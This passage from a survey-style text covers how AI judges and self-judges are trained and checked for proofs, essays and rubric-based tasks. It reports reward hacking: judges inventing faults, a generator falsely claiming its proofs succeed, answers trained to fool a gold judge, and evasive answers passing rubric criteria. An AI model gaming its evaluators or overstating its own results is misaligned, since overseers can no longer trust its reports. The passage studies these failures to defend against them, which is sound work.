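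A judge could earn this reward in full by giving a bad proof the right mark, even if it invented the faults it reported. The mathematicians therefore also marked the judge's written analyses, and these marks were used to train a second judge, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported faults were real. Adding the meta-verifier's score to the first judge's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, without making its marks for the proofs less accurate. But the meta-verifier used in training also measured this improvement, so the figure may be too high.

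The generator had the same weakness as other self-judges. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim success even where the separate judge easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues trained it to assess itself honestly with the reward

*R* = 0.76 × proof mark + 0.24 × (1 − |own mark − proof mark|) × quality of self-assessment.

The separate judge marks the proof. If the response has the right format and the self-assessment is otherwise sound, a correct proof that the generator rates as correct earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator rates it as worthless and 0 if the generator rates it as correct. The generator's rating of its own proof therefore earns a reward only when it matches the separate judge's.

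As proofs became harder to mark, the system began to label them itself. The judge analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. If enough analyses reported faults that the meta-verifier confirmed, the proof received the lowest mark that any analysis had given it. If no analysis found a valid fault, it received full marks. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced all human ones, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels they checked agreed well with experts' judgments.

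Repeated analysis catches faults that the judge detects only some of the time. If one analysis finds a fault 20 per cent of the time, 64 independent analyses will almost certainly find it. But if the judge never detects a certain kind of fault, all 64 analyses will miss it. Automatic labelling would then mark proofs with that fault as correct and reinforce the mistake.

The strongest evidence for the system is a human check of its highest-scoring proofs. In a search on competition problems, a single model wrote, judged and revised proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or the search reached its limit. Experts then marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. The check covers few problems, but it tests the proofs where a self-judge's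 mistakes matter most. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a comparison, but this is weaker evidence because its own judge did the marking.

*SPELL* (2025) grounds a self-judge in documents. One model writes questions and reference answers from a text, answers the questions, and compares its answers with the references. The references give the judge more evidence than how plausible an answer looks, but if the model misreads the text when writing a reference answer, the later comparison will repeat the error.

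### Essays, research ideas and designs

For work with no answer key, the most direct outside evidence is a blind comparison by people. If readers compare essays written before and after training, detecting a 60 to 40 preference takes about 195 independent comparisons at a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. Detecting a 55 to 45 preference takes about 780.

A model is a risky replacement for these readers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which training against a judge that reasoned before scoring produced answers that also fooled the stronger model used as the gold judge. The answers won 89.6 per cent of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark, so an auditor relying on such a judge would have concluded that the training had worked very well.

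Experts can give more useful evidence if they answer narrow questions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual criticisms in reviews of research papers. They first decided whether a criticism's main point was correct. They judged its significance only if it was correct, and whether the evidence was sufficient only if it was also significant. The same sequence could keep a research idea from earning credit for importance when its central claim is wrong.

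Written criticism also gives more information than a preference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20 to 30 per cent of judges' correct choices between two answers came with flawed explanations, since a judge can guess the better answer half the time. They then had GPT-5-mini decide whether such explanations were sound. It was right 49 per cent of the time when assessing them directly and 86 per cent when comparing them with the main points of a human critique. The test had only 49 examples, but the difference is large.

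Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained another model on a small set of them to predict the resulting score, and kept updating it as the judge changed. This worked about as well as having human critiques for every example. *EnGRICH* (2026) also checks a judge's critiques, using a list of key points. It first removes the judge's final choice, so the checker assesses the reasons without seeing that choice.

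A rubric can help a judge apply expert knowledge to cases that no expert has read. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends basing rubrics on experts or good substitutes for them. Gupta and Joshi report that, in that work, models trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on a health benchmark, against 35.9 with reference answers. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns rubrics from experts' margin comments on documents, including research proposals. In five of six fields, the learned rubrics covered more of the criteria in a reference rubric, though a language model judged the coverage.

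Rubrics can have loopholes too. *Rubricon* (2026) looks for criteria that an evasive answer would pass. For example, a blank answer would meet the criterion "Does not fabricate data". It replaces these criteria with positive requirements, such as using the figures in the question. *Rubrics as Rewards* keeps some negative criteria because they catch common, serious errors. The two approaches are compatible if an answer must also meet positive requirements. *Rubricon* also removes criteria that reward labelling assumptions, and this removal could discourage honesty about uncertainty.

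A better judge can't fix a bad rubric. In work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), cited by Gupta and Joshi, a strong judge avoided the growing errors that a weak judge made when applying a rubric. But judges that weren't given the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent of prompts.

Many open-ended tasks have parts that can be checked. *Dr.Credit* (2026) trains models to write research reports and bases part of the reward on whether the cited pages support the claims. *SkillCoach* (2026), which develops rubrics for AI agents, accepts a change to a rubric only if results on a separate check run by a program don't get worse, and rejects changes that only make the judge more confident. Bridge design could work the same way. Designs would be admitted based on a calculation of the load they can bear, and the judge would choose only among those.
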